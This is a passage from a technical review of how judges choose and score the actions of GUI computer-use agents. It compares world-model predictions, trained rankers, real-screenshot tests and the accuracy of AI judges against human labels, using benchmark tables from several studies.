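### The same comparison on recorded steps

Xu and colleagues do make the missing comparison for recorded steps, scored against demonstrations. In their "best of three" condition, the model apparently chooses among its own candidates without seeing predicted next screens. The last column is pass@3, the highest score any judge could reach by choosing among the three candidates.

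| Proposer | First choice | Judge alone | Changes-only text | Full text | Rendered code | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | 64.4% | 62.7% | 64.8% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.8% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4% | 50.4% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% | 74.7% | 75.2% |

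Giving the judge predictions of the next screen raised the two Qwen models' scores by about a point at most. It raised MAI-UI-8B's score by two to three points, but most of that gain offset the drop caused by the judge without predictions. Text describing only the changes lowered GPT-5.4's score here, although it raised it on live tasks. Diffusion images were the worst format for most proposers and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 62.1%.

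Gemini's first choice was right on only 46% of steps, but at least one of its three candidates was right on 72%. A judge therefore had more room to improve on Gemini's first choices than on any other proposer's, which may be why Gemini also gained the most on live tasks.

### A result that equals the ceiling

Gemini's figure for rendered code is odd because it equals the ceiling to two decimal places, both overall and in each of the three parts of the test: unseen apps, unseen tasks and familiar ones. A judge reaches the ceiling only by picking a correct action on every step where one is available.

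Other figures make perfect selection hard to believe, though it is possible in principle. Accuracy for action types, such as click or scroll, was 81.7%, slightly below its ceiling of 82.7%. If selection had been perfect, the judge would have made no mistakes where a fully correct candidate existed, yet would have chosen the wrong type on roughly a tenth of the steps where the best candidate had only its type right. With text predictions, the same model achieved no more than about a third of the possible gain. On live tasks, rendered code improved Gemini's score by less than three points.

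Xu and colleagues note that the result matches the ceiling but do not explain why. A copying error in the table would explain it, as would a scoring script that gave credit whenever any candidate was correct. Until someone reproduces the figure, it is poor evidence that a judge can use rendered screens perfectly. The figure for GPT-5.4, which is within half a point of its ceiling, also deserves some caution.

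### How a wrong prediction spoils a good action

One AndroidWorld task requires the agent to click the same button in a browser several times. The agent in Mobile-Agent-v3.5 did this correctly, but the world model predicted that the page would not change, so the judge classified the agent as stuck in a loop and scored the correct click at −0.8 or −1.0. Xu and colleagues trace the losses in this framework to cases like this one, where the planner had already chosen the right action but the world model could not predict how that particular app would respond.

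A world model can also predict different results for the same action, as it did for the two identical taps that the judge scored −0.8 and 0.9. Similarly, in a Coursera task, Tang and colleagues found that two equivalent clicks received different scores because their predicted pages differed. Their own ranker, which uses no predictions, gave both clicks the same score. Even if a program merged such duplicates, the remaining prediction could still be wrong.

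Text predictions also led the judge to overrate waiting. With changes-only text, the share of steps on which Gemini 3 Flash chose the right type of action fell from 77.2% to 64.2%, because the judge often gave "wait" a high score. The share of fully correct steps still rose because the judge also chose better click positions. The judging prompt includes an instruction to reject plausible changes that don't advance the task, which should have ruled out most waiting. Perhaps "wait" scored well because its prediction is the easiest to get right. An unchanged page has no garbled text or surprising dialog that might lower its score.

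### When the candidates are all the same

A judge has no alternative to choose when the proposer suggests the same action three times. To estimate how often this might happen, Xu and colleagues measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's average entropy was 0.08 on AndroidControl and 0.15 on AITZ, which both test phone tasks, and 0.26 on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Yet the model was right on only 51% of the AITZ steps, compared with 88% of the MMBench questions.

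As a result, the world model was used for only 45% of the actions sampled from Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 85% for GPT-5.4 and 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. A better prediction can't help on steps where the world model isn't used.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways around this on AITZ, where Qwen3-VL-8B's first choice was correct on 56.0% of steps. In one, the agent saw the predicted result of its action and could then change the action. With full-text predictions, accuracy was 57.1% when the agent reconsidered every step and 61.3% when it reconsidered only the steps where its entropy was high, about one-eighth of the total. Reconsidering every step presumably led the agent to abandon many correct actions.

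In the other, the world model predicted the result of acting on each of the roughly 35 elements on the screen before the agent chose. Accuracy reached 70.4% with rendered code, higher than the 66.0% ceiling for nine sampled candidates, but this used about 55 times as many tokens as the plain agent. No version listed every element without predictions, so much of the gain may come from putting the right action on the list. Xu and colleagues conclude that predictions work better before the agent proposes anything than as evidence for a judge afterwards, but the missing comparison leaves that conclusion open.

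### Fixed predictions, different judges

Tang and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the judge. In the first, they varied only the judging. For each of 3,000 recorded Android steps, the proposer had supplied up to three candidate actions, and a world model called Code2World-8B had predicted the resulting page, in code, for each candidate. The table shows how much each judge changed the share of correct actions compared with the proposer's first choice.

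| Judge | Form of the prediction | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also the proposer | Original | −1.4 (−2.3 to −0.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | +1.7 (0.6 to 2.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original (code) | +2.5 (1.3 to 3.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Accessibility tree or plain text | +1.2 |

The same predictions helped one judge and harmed another. For Opus 4.8, rewriting them as plain text or as an accessibility tree halved the gain. The difference is only about 40 steps out of 3,000, and the rewritten versions have no published intervals, so part of it may be chance. Looking further ahead didn't help either, with a gain of 1.8 points for two predicted steps and 1.9 for three.

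Xu and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. With the same proposer on AITZ, replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.1% when the predicted screens were rendered from code, but only from 56.7% to 56.9% when the predictions were text describing only the changes.

If a result depends this much on the judge, a headline such as "the world model added 2.5 points" credits the wrong component, or at least too few of them. Tang and colleagues propose measuring the decision value of a world model instead:

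decision value = performance of a judge with predictions − performance of a matched judge without them

"Matched" means both judges start from the same model and train on the same candidates and labels, using the same procedure. They differ only in whether the input includes the predicted page.

### A ranker that needs no predictions

To apply this definition, Tang and colleagues needed a good judge that works without predicted next screens. Their judge, Direct Action Ranking (DAR), takes the goal, the current screenshot, the list of elements and one candidate action, and a trained scoring layer outputs a single score. DAR is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, whose original weights stay fixed. Training adjusts about 87 million added parameters, around 1% of the total.

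The labels come from about 26,000 recorded steps. A candidate has y = 1 if it matches the demonstrated action and y = 0 otherwise. If sₖ is the score of candidate k and P is the set of matching candidates, training minimises

L = L_rank + 0.5 × L_match

L_rank = −(1/|P|) Σ log(exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)), summed over k in P

L_match = −(1/K) Σ [yₖ log σ(sₖ) + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − σ(sₖ))], summed over all k

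The ranking term compares candidate actions for the same screen and falls as the matching action's score rises relative to the others. The matching term applies to each candidate separately and raises or lowers its score according to its label.

Suppose "Repeat" scores 2, "Save" 1 and waiting −1, and the demonstrator tapped "Repeat". The softmax gives "Repeat" 71% of the weight, so the ranking term is 0.35. The matching term is 0.58, mostly because a score of 1 for "Save" corresponds to a 73% probability that it is correct. The total loss is 0.64. Adding 3 to every score would leave the ranking term at 0.35 but raise the matching term to 2.05, because both wrong actions would then have a high predicted probability of being correct. Only the matching term trains the judge when all the candidates are wrong, because the ranking term is then zero.

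On the recorded steps, the ranker separated matching from non-matching candidates with an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.775 for the proposer's own confidence. With only 2,000 training steps, the ranker still reached 0.900.

### What the predictions added to the ranker

Tang and colleagues then trained a second version that also received the predicted page, once with candidates from each of two proposers. Adding the predictions changed AUROC by −0.0003 in one case and +0.0005 in the other, and both 95% intervals stay within 0.004 of zero. By comparison, learning from demonstrations had raised AUROC by 0.17 to 0.18 over the proposer's confidence.

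This is the cleanest evidence in the three studies, and it fits the argument that a prediction made from the same screen contains no new observation. The ranker's training had probably given it most of the world model's information about how apps respond.

The labels limit the result, however, because they count only the demonstrated action as correct. If a prediction showed that another action would also work, a judge that used it to approve that action would be marked wrong. AUROC is also an imperfect proxy for task success. Removing the matching term lowered success on AndroidWorld by 6 points but lowered AUROC only from 0.957 to 0.934. Tang and colleagues accept that the matched test can't rule out a benefit on live tasks, but a difference below 0.004 seems unlikely to translate into a large one.

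### The ranker on live tasks

Tang and colleagues next ran the ranker on AndroidWorld without retraining it, with three proposers whose candidates it had never seen. The two middle columns show results for a prompted judge with predictions from Code2World-8B. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Proposer | First choice | Predictions, separate judge | Predictions, proposer as judge | Direct ranker |
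|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 18.1 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8 | 42.2 | 40.8 | 46.6 |

The ranker raised the proposers' scores by 16.4, 11.5 and 5.8 points, and it beat the prompted judges by 4.3 to 11.5 points. The 4.3-point lead is barely significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for the nine comparisons). Replacing the world model with gWorld-8B changed the prompted judges' results by −0.5 to +4.3 points, and the ranker still beat them.

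This table shows that a small trained judge can beat a system that combines prediction and prompting, with only one short scoring pass per candidate. It does not measure how useful the predictions are, because the ranker was trained while the other judges had only instructions, as Tang and colleagues point out.

Qwen3-VL-8B alone completed 23.9% of the tasks here, against 40.1% and 57.2% on the same benchmark in the two frameworks that Xu and colleagues used. The framework around the model evidently matters more than any judge in either study, and the ranker's 35.3% is lower than what the simple M3A agent achieved with no judge. Nobody has shown that the ranker would add 11 points to an agent that already completes 57%, and its gain shrank as the proposers improved.

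### Unfamiliar apps and web pages

Predictions should help most where the judge lacks experience, but the world model may lack the same experience. Tang and colleagues compared how well different scores separated matching from non-matching candidates on 488 steps from 14 Korean apps. The proposers' confidence reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, while prompted judges given predictions reached only 0.58 to 0.69, whichever world model they used. The ranker reached 0.88 to 0.91 without any Korean training. The comparison doesn't show whether the prompted judges would have scored higher without the predictions.

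The results were partly reversed on MiniWob, a set of small web tasks for which Tang and colleagues trained a separate ranker on web pages. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the proposer, the success rate was 28.5% without a judge, 32.0% with the ranker and 38.9% with predictions and a separate judge. With Qwen3-VL-235B, the ranker did best at 44.4%, compared with 43.5% without a judge and 40.8% with predictions and a separate judge.

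The opposite happened on tasks that involve choosing a date. The two proposers scored 85% and 90% alone, but every combination of predictions and prompted judge scored 0%. The paper doesn't explain why. Such a consistent failure looks more like a fault in how the pipeline handled date pickers than a general weakness of prediction, and without it the prompted judges would have scored higher.

### Real screenshots instead of predictions

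One objection to every result so far is that today's world models are just not good enough. Nguyen and colleagues addressed this by replacing the world model's predictions with real screenshots. For each candidate action, they copied the virtual machine running the desktop, executed the action on the copy and showed the judge the resulting screen. Fewer than 1% of these screens differed from what the agent later saw, mostly because of changing adverts and colours, so no world model could predict much better.

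The test used the 360 OSWorld tasks, each with a written tutorial. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed within 50 steps. In every setup shown, the proposer has the tutorial, and so does any judge.

| What the judge sees | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 45.6 | 51.7 | 68.2 |
| Tutorial, no future screens | 46.8 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Tutorial and predicted text, one step | 40.2 | 54.0 | 71.7 |
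| Tutorial and real screenshot, one step | 43.1 | 57.5 | 70.7 |
| Tutorial and real screenshots, three steps | 47.5 | 58.0 | 72.3 |

Perfect knowledge of the next screen changed success by −3.7 to +0.1 points. Seeing three real steps ahead added about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Two of the three models did worse with predicted text than with no prediction.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-VL-32B, real future screenshots did help without tutorials, but only when the judge saw two steps ahead. Without future screenshots, the judge completed 43.8% of tasks within 15 steps and 47.4% within 50. With two future steps, it completed 48.0% and 50.6%. With one, it completed 44.7% and 46.8%, about the same as with none. Most systems, including those of Xu and colleagues, predict one step.

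The alarm page suggests why predicting only one step ahead can be too little. "Repeat" opens a list of unticked days, while "Save" leads to a list with the new alarm on it, so an accurate prediction makes "Save" look better even though it is the wrong action. Predicting a second step would show the days being set, which would make the value of "Repeat" clear.

### What the judge itself contributes

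The main results of Nguyen and colleagues also show how a judge affects success when it sees no future screens of any kind. Each cell gives the change in success, in points, when the agent uses three candidate actions and a judge instead of a single proposed action.

| Model | No tutorial, 15 steps | No tutorial, 50 steps | Tutorial, 15 steps | Tutorial, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.9 | −2.0 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
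| Qwen3-VL-32B | +1.3 | +2.5 | +3.9 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +2.8 |

The average gain is 0.3 points without tutorials and 2.7 points with them. On ScienceBoard, a set of 169 tasks in scientific software, the judge raised the two larger models' scores by 3.5 and 1.4 points without tutorials, and by 4.1 points each with them.

The small effect of the judge without tutorials makes Gemini 3 Flash's 16-point gain harder to interpret. If the judge alone added as little on phones as it did here, most of the gain would come from the predictions. But that small effect may not carry over to phones, because Gemini's candidates left far more room for selection and Gemini is a different judge from a different model family.

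### Where real outcomes made a difference

Nguyen and colleagues looked at 40 tasks that the judge failed when given only a tutorial but solved when given real screenshots. In most of these tasks, the tutorial was partly right but missed a step.

In one task, the agent had to travel to Neptune in Celestia, a space simulator. The tutorial listed three methods: pressing G, right-clicking and double-clicking. It didn't mention that pressing G works only after a click on the main view. Without future screenshots, the agent pressed G, nothing happened, and it ran out of its five steps. When given real future screenshots, it saw that only right-clicking worked and chose that. A world model missing the same information as the tutorial would probably have predicted that all three methods would work.

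For the strongest model, real screenshots raised success in Celestia from 41.4% to between 45.5% and 54.5%. In Lean, a program for writing formal proofs, they lowered it from 28.2% to about 18%. Celestia and Lean have only 33 and 26 tasks, and the change over all 169 tasks was not significant.

In most of the 2,116 failed runs with real screenshots, the judge misread the evidence it had, most often when deciding whether the task was finished. In one case, the judge saw an accurate picture of the final state in the code editor VS Code, with unwanted folders still listed at the side, and judged the task successful, so a more accurate prediction of that screen would not have changed the verdict.

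### How far the three studies agree

The studies by Tang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues compensate well for each other's weaknesses. The matched test used a trained judge but imperfect predictions, while the screenshot test used perfect predictions but untrained judges. One study scored recorded steps on phones against demonstrations, and the other scored finished tasks on desktops. Both found that seeing one step ahead adds almost nothing when the judge has another good source of guidance, either training or a tutorial.

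That last condition matters because most agents have neither. Each tutorial covered the exact task being attempted, and for 69% of the OSWorld tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash had written the tutorial after searching the web and looking at the opening screen. The comparison without tutorials is more relevant to an ordinary agent, but it covers only one model and shows a benefit only at two steps.

Nguyen and colleagues used only Qwen models of at most 32 billion parameters as judges. Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 with predictions, but only on recorded steps, and they published no result for the same model without predictions. None of the three studies tested a strong general model as a judge of live tasks both with and without a predicted screen. Xu and colleagues reported their largest gain with such a model on live tasks, so that gain may be partly due to the predictions.

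It seems best for a developer to start by running the judge without predictions, which takes less compute and shows whether a world model could add anything. With a few thousand labelled steps, training a ranker is the better-supported next step. After that, the prediction that takes the least compute to try is a written description of the changes, which should be switched off where the agent already plans well. If the environment can be copied, trying the action on the copy shows the judge the actual result, which no world model can supply, but a copy is rarely available for a live bank account or a message to another person.

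## How accurate judges are against human labels

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by having people label actions or runs as good or bad, then comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends such an audit before anyone treats a judge's scores as evidence. The measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases and the quality of the labels as well as on the judge.

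### Four measures and the effect of the mix

A judge can accept a good action, accept a bad one, reject a good one or reject a bad one. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- precision = good actions accepted / all actions accepted
- negative predictive value (NPV) = bad actions rejected / all actions rejected
- recall = good actions accepted / all good actions
- false positive rate = bad actions accepted / all bad actions

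Precision and NPV tell a developer how far to trust an acceptance or a rejection. They change with the mix of good and bad actions, even if the judge treats each kind exactly as before. Take a judge that accepts 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, and give it 100 actions from three different agents:

| | A fifth are good | Half are good | Nine-tenths are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions accepted | 18 | 45 | 81 |
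| Bad actions accepted | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| Good actions rejected | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Bad actions rejected | 64 | 40 | 8 |
| Precision | 53% | 82% | 98% |
| NPV | 97% | 89% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 85% | 89% |

If π is the share of good actions, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Nearly half of the judge's acceptances are wrong when the agent is weak, and more than half of its rejections are wrong when the agent is strong. If a system blocked the strong agent's actions whenever the judge rejected them, most of the blocked actions would be correct. The judge is most accurate with the strong agent, at 89%, but accepting every action would have scored 90%.

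Many of the benchmarks below contain about as many good cases as bad ones, so their precision figures don't apply directly to a live agent, whose actions may be mostly good or mostly bad.

### Key actions on the desktop

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, labelled 272 runs by seven agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks. Within those runs, annotators also labelled 346 key actions, 182 of them good and 164 bad. By their definition, a good action raises the chance that the run will succeed:

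P(success | after the action) > P(success | before it)

The annotators looked for good actions that helped a lot without being obvious, and for bad actions that looked reasonable but did real harm. Tapping "Save" before the weekdays are set would be a key bad action. The annotators mostly left out redundant actions, which are harder to label reliably. The benchmark therefore tests judges on difficult steps, so their accuracy on an average action may be higher.

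Lin and colleagues tested seven open models with three published prompt templates. With ZeroGUI, the model judges only whether the whole run succeeded. With OpenCUA-Reflector, it judges one step and is given the run only up to the screen that followed that step. With SE-WSM, it is given the whole run and identifies the outcome, any redundant steps and the first mistake, so this template can be used to judge both steps and runs. The models judge every step after it has been executed. Each cell below gives precision, NPV and accuracy for single actions, in percent.

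| Judge | OpenCUA-Reflector | SE-WSM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 / 49.4 / 52.0 | 56.7 / 54.2 / 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 60.3 / 64.8 / 61.7 | 65.3 / 62.4 / 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.5 / 64.8 / 60.1 | 58.7 / 67.1 / 60.7 |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 64.0 / 78.5 / 67.9 | 69.5 / 64.2 / 66.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 64.6 / 61.8 / 63.3 | 56.6 / 64.2 / 58.1 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 61.6 / 61.5 / 61.6 | 57.4 / 68.8 / 59.5 |
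| SE-WSM-7B | – | 58.7 / 52.0 / 54.9 |

Accepting every action would give 53% precision and 53% accuracy, so the smallest Qwen model was hardly better than no judge. The best model, GLM-4.5V, was right about two-thirds of the time. With OpenCUA-Reflector, it accepted 89% of the good actions but also 55% of the bad ones. At those rates, if nine in ten of an agent's actions were good, precision would be about 94%, but NPV (the share of rejected actions that are actually bad) would be only 31%. Ordinary bad actions are probably easier to spot than the ones in this benchmark, so the real NPV would probably be somewhat higher.

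Specialised training didn't reliably help. GUI-Owl-32B, which was trained to operate computers, was slightly less accurate than its general base model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. SE-WSM-7B was trained specifically to judge runs, but only on 43 tasks in Chrome, and it also scored below its general base model. Lin and colleagues attribute GUI-Owl-32B's lower accuracy to weaker reasoning, noting that it wrote much shorter explanations than its base model.

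Newer models have superseded all seven judges, and at least one newer model does much better. In the comparison by Shang and colleagues, GPT-5 reached 77.7% on the same benchmark with OpenCUA-Reflector, ten points above GLM-4.5V. The single-judge figures in the table come from the 2025 text of *CUARewardBench*. They may have changed slightly in the 2026 conference version, because its abstract gives results for combined judges that differ from the 2025 results by one or two points.

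### Candidate actions before execution

OS-Critic Bench, the benchmark in *OS-Oracle*, is closer to the task of choosing an agent's next action, because the judge never sees the action's result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed one action for each screenshot, and human experts decided whether it would advance the task. *OS-Oracle* reports 738 such actions (438 on phones, 152 on desktops and 148 on websites), half of them good and half bad. The judge receives the request, the earlier actions, the screenshot and the proposed action, then writes a critique that ends in "Yes" or "No".

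The published results are accuracy and F1, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A lenient judge can get a misleadingly high F1 here. Half of the actions are good, so a judge that always answered "Yes" would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. GPT-4o scored 67.4%. Given the even split, accuracy and F1 together determine how many good and bad actions a judge accepted. The two middle columns below come from that calculation.

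| Judge | Good actions accepted | Bad actions accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 31% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 41% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67% | 33% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 54% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64% | 43% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 65% | 58.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 90% | 75% | 57.5% |
| ScaleCUA-32B | 88% | 86% | 51.0% |

The top three are too close to rank, because sampling error alone is nearly two points for each. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted about a third of the bad actions and rejected about a third of the good ones. The last two models in the table are GUI agents, and both accepted most of the actions. ScaleCUA-32B hardly distinguished good actions from bad. OS-Oracle-7B, which was trained on this task, reached 68.0%, about the same as GPT-5.

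All four commercial models were least accurate on websites, where GPT-5 was 59.5% accurate. The sampling error for the 148 web cases is about four points, which can't alone explain why GPT-5 was 14 points more accurate on desktops.

GPT-5 is about ten points less accurate here than on the key desktop actions. The missing second screenshot may explain part of that difference, but the two benchmarks also differ in platform and in how their actions were chosen. Every commercial model in the table now has a successor, so the 68% figure for the best general judge is dated. It is still the most direct human-labelled evidence on judging GUI actions in advance.

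### Every step of a run

Real runs contain many routine steps between the important ones. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every executed step in 278 runs from phones, desktops and websites. Only about 500 of the 5,634 steps were errors, so a judge that called every step correct would be about 91% accurate. Wan and colleagues therefore report how well judges found the errors. The last column of the table is equivalent to NPV.

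| Judging method | Models | Errors found | Flagged steps that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 30.6% | 49.5% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% | 17.0% |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.6% | 66.7% |

Although these judges could look at the whole run, the best of them, CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini, missed more than half of the errors, and about half of its warnings were false. It wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct steps, but correct steps outnumbered errors by about ten to one, so even that low rate made its warnings unreliable.

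Two features of the test probably lowered the scores. Wan and colleagues kept runs for which their own system found no strong evidence of either success or failure. They also added a prompt for step verdicts to CUAJudge and OS-Themis, which don't normally give verdicts in this form. Still, the low share of errors found fits Shang and colleagues' result. Their judge rejected only half of the bad actions when it assessed a whole run as one group.

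### Verdicts on whole runs

Lin and colleagues found that whole runs were easier to judge than key actions. Of their 272 runs, 139 succeeded and 133 failed. Each cell again gives precision, NPV and accuracy, in percent.

| Judge | ZeroGUI | SE-WSM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.8 / 65.0 / 62.1 | 63.1 / 57.1 / 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70.9 / 76.1 / 72.8 | 80.0 / 71.7 / 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.0 / 72.1 / 71.0 | 78.6 / 74.5 / 76.5 |
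| GLM-4.5V-106B | 76.8 / 90.4 / 82.0 | 82.9 / 77.6 / 80.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 69.0 / 68.8 / 68.4 | 68.4 / 72.4 / 69.9 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 69.0 / 73.7 / 71.0 | 75.0 / 71.4 / 73.2 |
| SE-WSM-7B | – | 70.0 / 52.2 / 54.8 |

With the SE-WSM template, which covers both tasks, six of the seven judges were 4 to 16 points more accurate on runs than on actions. Part of that gap must come from the choice of cases, since the annotators chose bad actions that looked reasonable. The exception, SE-WSM-7B, had a precision of 70% but accepted only 20% of the successful runs, so a developer who used it to collect good examples would discard four out of five of them.

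For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks, and six experts labelled them. The scores below are for the 1,106 runs in the test set. The first five judges use Lù and colleagues' short prompt with the final page as an accessibility tree, and the last two reproduce earlier designs.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
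| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Method of Pan and colleagues, with GPT-4o and captions | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| NNetNav, with Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision overall, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. Precision varied widely between sets of tasks. GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, which consists of basic office tasks, and 63.0% on WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer ones. This drop may be partly because the agents succeeded on only 9% to 18% of the WorkArena++ tasks, which left many failed runs that a judge could wrongly accept.

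### Newer judges on the same web runs

The judges that Lù and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have replaced them. Later scores on AgentRewardBench show higher precision but often much lower recall. Wan and colleagues report 82.0% precision and 47.8% recall for WebJudge with o4-mini, and 75.2% precision and 53.6% recall for CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found the same pattern on 292 of the runs, 32% of which had succeeded. The judges saw the agent's actions, its shortened reasoning and an outline of the final page, but no screenshots. General language models had 77% to 89% precision and 35% to 65% recall. Kev-4B, a small model that outputs decisions instead of written answers, had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall. Given the share of successes, these figures imply that the general models accepted at most about 9% of the failed runs and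 Kev-4B about 22%.

The newer general models therefore seem to be stricter. That helps when a developer wants clean training examples, but it may hurt when a rejection makes the agent try again, since Pan and colleagues found that repeating a finished task usually ruined it. Strictness also depends on the threshold, which was 0.5 in this test. A lower threshold would accept more of the successes, but also more of the failures.

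Progress looks smaller when measured by F1, which counts both false positives and false negatives. Wan and colleagues' trained judge, SeekJudge-9B, reached an F1 of 76.6% on AgentRewardBench, the highest in their comparison. But the comparison omits the GPT-4o judge of Lù and colleagues, which had already reached 75.9%. SeekJudge-9B also scored 75.9% when Wan and colleagues fitted its scoring rule and threshold on runs other than those being tested. Its precision was about four points higher than GPT-4o's, and it is a far smaller model.

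### One judge, different agents

Developers often use a judge to estimate an agent's success rate. Even a judge with constant error rates gets this wrong in a predictable way:

judged success rate = F + (R − F) × true success rate

The judge that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures would report a 34% success rate for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, and 76% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. It overestimates the weaker agent and underestimates the stronger one, but still ranks them correctly.

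Real judges' error rates vary. The table shows the success rates of four agents on WebArena, which Lù and colleagues measured in three ways.

| Agent | Human experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated three of the agents' scores by 5 to 9 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19, which put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, although the experts had placed it 9 points behind. Each agent attempted at most 100 tasks, so the exact order is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a 19-point error.

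Li (2026) tested for this problem in coding and customer-service agents in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. In all seven judge tests, the judge's error rates differed between agents even after Li accounted for the task and its true outcome. In the coding tests, judges accepted a larger share of the failed work from more capable agents. If the same holds for GUI agents, a judge validated on a weak proposer's mistakes will miss more of a strong proposer's mistakes, which are probably more plausible.

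In Li's coding tests, using a judge's error rates on an old agent to correct the results for its successor raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A developer who changes the proposer therefore needs new labels for the new proposer's actions.

### When the labels are wrong

All these measures depend on the labels being right. When the labels come from demonstrations, valid actions that differ from the demonstration count as errors, which can distort a judge's scores considerably. Suppose 50 of 100 candidate actions would advance the task, but only 40 of those 50 match what the demonstrator did. A perfect judge accepts all 50 and scores 80% precision, with a false positive rate of 17%. For this reason, *OS-Oracle* used human experts and had them accept valid actions that departed from the recorded route.

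Scripted checks have a similar fault when they judge whole runs. Against the expert labels of Lù and colleagues, the benchmarks' own checks had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, so they rejected 44% of the successful runs. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence fails, because the check accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park". Scripts can also go out of date. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about a company's chief executive changes when the company appoints a new one.

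A judge scored against such a script is marked wrong even when it correctly disagrees with the script. Wan and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a judge on about 1,000 runs and found 71 disagreements with the scripted result. A person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with Codex on 48 of them, so only 23 of the 71 errors counted against Codex by the script were errors by the human standard. The review covered only the disagreements, so it couldn't find runs on which Codex and the script were both wrong.

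Human labels are better, but they also contain errors. Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one agent's WebArena runs, and the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. If both accepted about the same share of runs, Cohen's κ was about 0.78. If they also made independent mistakes equally often, each was wrong on about 6% of runs, and a perfect judge would agree with either expert on only about 94%. The annotators discussed disputed cases until they agreed, which should make the final labels more reliable than one person's labels.

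People are much less reliable on harder runs. An expert who had not helped label the 278 runs of Wan and colleagues judged them from the same evidence as the models and matched the final labels on 80.9% of them. The table compares that expert with two of the judges on those runs.

| Judge of the whole run | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9% |
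| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% |

Codex was not far behind the human, though it rejected more of the successes. It may have had a slight advantage, since Wan and colleagues had used it to find suspicious labels. Codex flagged 51 labels, which only the two annotators could change. They corrected 12 and dropped 7 cases they couldn't settle.

### Eleven judges on the same runs

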